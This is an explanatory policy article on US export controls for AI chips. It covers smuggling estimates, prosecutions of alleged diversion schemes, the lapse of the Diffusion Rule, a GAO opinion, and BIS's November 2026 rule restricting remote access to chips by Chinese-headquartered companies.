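Two research groups have tried to measure the smuggling. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, published in June 2025 by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The 90% range for that estimate is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

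Epoch's estimate is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, and the researchers guessed that reporters and investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of smuggling. They reached the 660,000 figure by combining the result with a second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each one sold, and giving the first estimate more weight.

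By Epoch's median figures, smuggling rose from 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. The guidance evidently didn't stop smuggling, but we can't tell from these figures whether it helped, because BIS issued it partway through 2025, just after Washington had restricted Nvidia's H20 and given Chinese buyers another reason to turn to smugglers.

Prosecutors have described many of the tactics on BIS's list. In August 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against two people behind ALX Solutions, a California company formed 20 days after the original controls took effect. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* notes that ALX allegedly named freight forwarders as the final users and failed a BIS check in Singapore. In November the department charged four people over Janford Realtor, a Florida front company. Janford had never completed a property deal,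 according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

Operation Gatekeeper followed in December 2025 and targeted a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. In American warehouses, the network's members allegedly replaced Nvidia's branding with that of a nonexistent company. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty, and the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

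The resemblance to BIS's list is unsurprising, since BIS based the list on schemes it had already identified and all three of these began before May 2025. Still, it suggests that a seller who asked about Janford's business, for example, would have had good reason to refuse the sale, though sellers may not ask.

### When the inspection itself is staged

The largest case raises more doubt about the guidance, because the alleged conspirators prepared for inspections. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company. Epoch AI puts the sales to that company at $2.5 billion, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China. Fortune (2026) reported that the defendants allegedly had thousands of replica servers set up in a warehouse to deceive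 auditors.

EconoTimes reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's site in August 2025, three months after BIS recommended site visits. Prosecutors say these were nonworking dummies and the real servers had already gone to China. In December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, a broker and others allegedly used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. The broker pleaded guilty in November 2026. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, the third man remains at large, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

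If the allegations are true, a seller could have followed BIS's best practice and learned nothing. The guidance also assumes that the people doing the checks want to find the truth. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). EconoTimes reports that 74 servers allegedly entered China.

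CNAS recommended in 2025 that chip designers add software that lets chips report their location, and that BIS encourage this through export licenses. Such reports would be harder to fake than a warehouse. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had since deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. CNAS also wanted more money for BIS, which had an annual enforcement budget of $55 million, while smugglers had probably earned $140 million from three reported deals.

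### Country caps, buyer checks and rented chips

The case for replacing country caps with guidance is that guidance puts the burden on suspicious buyers. Under the Diffusion Rule, a large order from a Polish research institute would have counted against Poland's cap even if nobody doubted where the chips were going. Under the guidance, the same institute would answer some questions and receive its chips. Morrison Foerster saw the change as narrowing the restrictions to focus on China and other D:5 countries.

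But the caps were also partly an anti-smuggling measure. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from another Washington think tank, CSIS, describes the old rule as targeting diversion through third countries. A cap limits how many chips can be diverted even when a buyer's lies go undetected. Megaspeed's reported imports were more than twice the 49,900 H100s that the basic cap would have allowed a country for 2025 through 2027. The periods overlap only partly, and a vetted operator could have exceeded the cap, but Megaspeed would first have had to pass BIS's own vetting. Neither system would probably have stopped smaller deals. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, far too few to reach a cap or a 10-megawatt threshold.

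The guidance was weakest on rented chips. According to Epoch AI, the controls in force in April 2026 generally allowed Chinese customers to use chips in foreign data centers, subject to restrictions on military uses and blacklisted users. A Chinese developer with no known military connection therefore had little reason to smuggle chips if it could rent enough in Johor. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers renting chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

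One argument for not restricting some of this business is that rented chips stay outside China, where an operator can cut off a customer, and the rent goes to a data center that buys American hardware. But cutting off a customer does not take back a model the customer has already trained. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would explicitly let BIS control remote access, and BIS addressed the issue in its November 2026 rule.

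## The promised replacement and the rule of November 2026

In May 2025, Commerce promised a "much simpler" replacement rule. A month later, Lutnick outlined a plan for approved American companies to run data centers for allies, but he didn't say which countries counted as allies, how many chips they could have or how a company would win approval. The department didn't publish a regulation until eighteen months after its promise, and that regulation dealt mainly with a different problem, Chinese companies renting chips abroad.

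### Separate deals and an abandoned draft

In the meantime, the administration dealt with governments and buyers one at a time. In November 2025 Commerce authorized sales to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. A GB300 is more than twice as powerful as an H100, so each company's allowance exceeded the basic cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for its whole country through 2027. Such licenses let Washington tailor its terms to each buyer, but the next government couldn't tell from them what it would have to offer.

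In July 2025, Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models and applications, and the government selects some and supports them with financing and diplomacy. Participants still need any license the EAR require, so the program could not replace the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China.

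A general replacement was drafted in March 2026, but the administration withdrew it the same month. The draft set requirements according to the size of the purchase, much like the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception, and tied the largest purchases to investment in the United States. That condition would have made Lutnick's bargain with the UAE a general policy. It could help keep computing power in America, but it would do little against smuggling, since a buyer's investment in the United States doesn't show whether its servers are still where they were shipped.

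### Was the press release itself a rule?

With no replacement in place, the Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations, and BIS was still declining to enforce it. On November 19, 2025, Senator Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, whether the press release announcing this policy was legally a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law, required BIS to send it to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it took effect. Congress can cancel a rule by joint resolution, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority.

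GAO answered on May 12, 2026, in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), accepting Commerce's position that the planned rescission was not yet reviewable. According to the law firm Pillsbury, this was because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule, so Congress had no final action to overturn. But GAO concluded that the release's non-enforcement instruction, which was already in effect, was a rule.

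The Act takes its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies regulate. A rule is an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, whatever the agency calls it. The instruction fits this definition because it set out how BIS would treat exporters' shipments from then on. The Act exempts internal procedures that don't substantially affect outsiders. Although the order was addressed to BIS's own enforcement staff, it spared exporters around the world from applying for licenses, and GAO found that no exemption applied.

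GAO cannot force an agency to comply, but Congress can act on its opinions. *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that when GAO finds that an agency should have submitted an action, both chambers treat the action as a rule and the date of the opinion as the date of submission. Warren had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record. If Congress had then passed a resolution, it would have canceled the instruction and left BIS with a worldwide license requirement and no formal policy of ignoring it.

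That was never likely, because Trump would have had to sign the resolution or Congress would have had to override his veto. BIS had not submitted the press release when Pillsbury wrote about the decision, and it never enforced the Diffusion Rule. But the opinion showed exporters how little protection they had. The regulations still required a license for a large shipment of H100s to Warsaw, and a company that shipped without one was relying on a press release that BIS could reverse by issuing another.

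### The missing rule for Chinese subsidiaries

Suppose a Chinese internet company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur ordered H100s in July 2025. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a license for such a sale because the parent company was headquartered in China. But the Diffusion Rule had merged this requirement into its worldwide license requirement, and BIS had then stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. A seller could argue that the only text requiring a license was in the rule BIS had stopped enforcing.

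BIS rejected this reading in guidance on May 31, 2026, more than a year after the press release. The guidance said the 2023 requirement still applied to subsidiaries outside China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* presents this as a clarification, saying that the pause covered only what the Diffusion Rule had added and that the older requirement "remains fully in force". Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) agrees about the requirement but says the guidance "closes an ambiguity" that the rollback had created.

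BIS has the stronger argument about what the law required. The Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement also covered the subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, so the regulations required a license throughout, under one provision or the other. The gap was in what companies could expect BIS to enforce. BIS caused that confusion, and a seller that shipped in July 2025 might reasonably ask for leniency because of it.

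### What the November rule removed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Like the Diffusion Rule, it is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS is still collecting comments. The comment period runs to January 19, 2027. The rule refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's terminology.

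The rule deleted the worldwide license requirement, which made the country caps pointless. It also removed the export classification for model weights and several exceptions to the license requirement. An American developer can therefore send the weights of its most advanced closed model to a data center in Riyadh without the license that classification would have required. The EAR's general restrictions on military users and blacklisted companies still apply, but BIS no longer has a control designed for weights.

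Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept an exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, as well as the broad foreign direct product rule. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, the exception is for developing, producing or storing chips and excludes companies with Chinese parents. It matters to countries such as Malaysia, where factories assemble and test chips they don't use themselves.

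BIS also tightened a separate rule that requires chip factories to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to do so when the designer comes from a country that needs a license for AI chips. The change is meant to stop a company that can't buy such chips from having its own design made in a third country.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

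BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that data centers could therefore rent chips to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a license. The new rule limits this practice, without ending it, by making the license for the hardware depend on who will use it. BIS did not declare renting itself to be an export.

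A seller now needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center, in any country, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. If a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs the license. BIS will decide applications case by case, with no presumption for or against approval.

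At 15,832 TPP per chip, it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. They would fill about 95 eight-chip servers and draw just under one megawatt. That is about a tenth of the power level at which BIS had told sellers in 2025 to look more closely at a site. About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also be enough to exceed the threshold. The Diffusion Rule had treated 26.9 million TPP a year, more than twice the threshold, as a small order for a buyer without Chinese ownership.

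The amount below the threshold is still useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has the H100's computing speed but slower connections between chips. A customer with 757 H100s could do that much computing in about five months. That would be plenty for adapting an existing model, though not enough to produce a leading one in late 2026.

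A customer might try to get around the limit by renting 700 chips at each of several sites. The rule partly addresses this by counting "linked data centers" together, meaning sites networked to share work and data as a single system. Sites without such links count separately. This distinction makes sense for training, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly. It is less effective for running finished models, since an operator can put a complete copy at each site and send every user to whichever has spare capacity.

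The Chinese retailer that rented 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a shopping assistant would now be well over the threshold. Its supplier would need a license even without knowing of any military use, unless the work counts as a "commercial recommender system". BIS exempted these systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it does not consider them the same security threat. A program that ranks shoes for each customer should qualify, but a language model that discusses shoes with customers probably would not. The supplier would need to know which one its customer was running, and could not tell from the chips alone because they can run both.

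### The deadline for existing customers

Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. They need to have the license by then, so even an operator that applies promptly depends on how fast BIS processes the application. Chips already in transit when the rule took effect can arrive under the old terms until December 21, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name.

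The legal basis is weaker for this deadline than for the rest of the rule. An operator in Johor may have bought its chips lawfully in 2024, when BIS's published position was that renting them out was not an export. If it keeps serving the same customer, it isn't obvious which new export or transfer BIS would be licensing. BIS threatens operators that miss the deadline with "future export restrictions". It can impose these by refusing them more chips, without having to prove that the old rental contract was illegal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable" and suggests that companies consider raising their concerns during the comment period.

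### Five countries with a new license requirement

The rule also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Elsewhere, the rule restores the requirements that existed before the Diffusion Rule. Those cover China and other embargoed countries, as well as many countries listed in the EAR over national security or missile concerns, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

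The effect on a company ordering 10,000 H100s for its own use depends on where it comes from:

| Buyer and location | Diffusion Rule as written | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| French company in France | No license, after certification | No license |
| Polish company in Poland | License, counted toward the country cap | No license |
| Emirati company in the UAE | License, counted toward the country cap | License |
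| Malaysian company in Malaysia | License, counted toward the country cap | License |
| American company in Malaysia | License under the cap, or vetted status | No license, but the seller reports the sale |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | License, normally refused | License |

The rule resolves Poland's complaint about second-tier status and is much simpler for most of Europe. In Malaysia, an American operator gets its chips more easily than a local one, which resembles the formula Lutnick gave the Senate in June 2025. He had described that formula as a way for allies to buy chips, but BIS has now applied something like it to countries it suspects of leaking them.

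The license requirement fixes a weakness in the 2025 guidance, which left the seller to judge an order from a new Singaporean cloud company for servers in Johor. An official will now review such an order before anything ships. A smuggler could set up in the Philippines instead, which is not on the list, but the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has also warned governments that tolerate evasion that they could face consequences such as import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

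### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention Lutnick and says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies usually present their regulations as their own work.

The rule came out days after Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, became a national controversy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for not having restricted Megaspeed sooner, saying "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his claim that Treasury, Defense and State had all favored restrictions but only Commerce could impose them. That claim is a little too simple,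 because a committee of several departments votes on additions to the Entity List, although Commerce chairs it and publishes the result.

Commerce defended itself by pointing to its investigation of Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes a joint statement with the Justice Department saying that Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singaporean police the following month, before Justice took over the criminal case. This answers the charge that Commerce ignored the company, but not Bessent's complaint that it could have restricted sales while the investigation continued.

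Whether Lutnick delayed the remote access rule itself is less clear. Raw Story's *Trump’s cabinet turns on Lutnick for stalling China AI chip crackdown* (2026) relays an Axios report that he was the main obstacle to a major policy on chips and China, a claim the administration disputes. Trump, who said he understood both sides, suggested that Lutnick may have delayed the Megaspeed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, Lutnick was weighing security against the trade truce, as Trump was.

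*Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report linking the Lutnick family firm to a Malaysian data center that may serve Tencent, the Chinese internet company. The new rule could directly affect such a data center, which raises a possible conflict of interest, but the reported link isn't evidence that the business influenced Lutnick's decisions.

Commerce may have wanted the press release to give Treasury credit after a public quarrel, or to make clear whom companies should blame. Either way, only BIS could put the text into the EAR, and Commerce will decide the license applications.

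### Early reactions

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the committee, welcomed the rule as "an important step" that closed a loophole China had used for years. On November 17, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Trump was then on a trip to Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

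The rule affected cloud companies immediately. AIAIAI.FYI reports that by December 5, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or canceled since the rule. The figure includes both lost contracts and ones that may resume once BIS grants a license, so the lasting damage could be much smaller. Still, it suggests that Chinese demand for rented chips was large and that operators did not think they could ignore the rule.

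SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China and run more of their finished models abroad. The rule covers both, but running models is easier to split among small, unconnected sites that each stay under 12 million TPP. To train in China, the laboratories would have to rely on Huawei's chips, smuggled Nvidia chips or whatever American chips BIS licenses for sale there.

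Southeast Asian operators need a license to buy new chips and may need another to keep their Chinese customers, while an American competitor in the same industrial park faces only the restriction on customers. The five governments have some reason to cooperate, since BIS can tighten the terms further. The week before the rule came out, Singapore confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers sent on to Malaysia.
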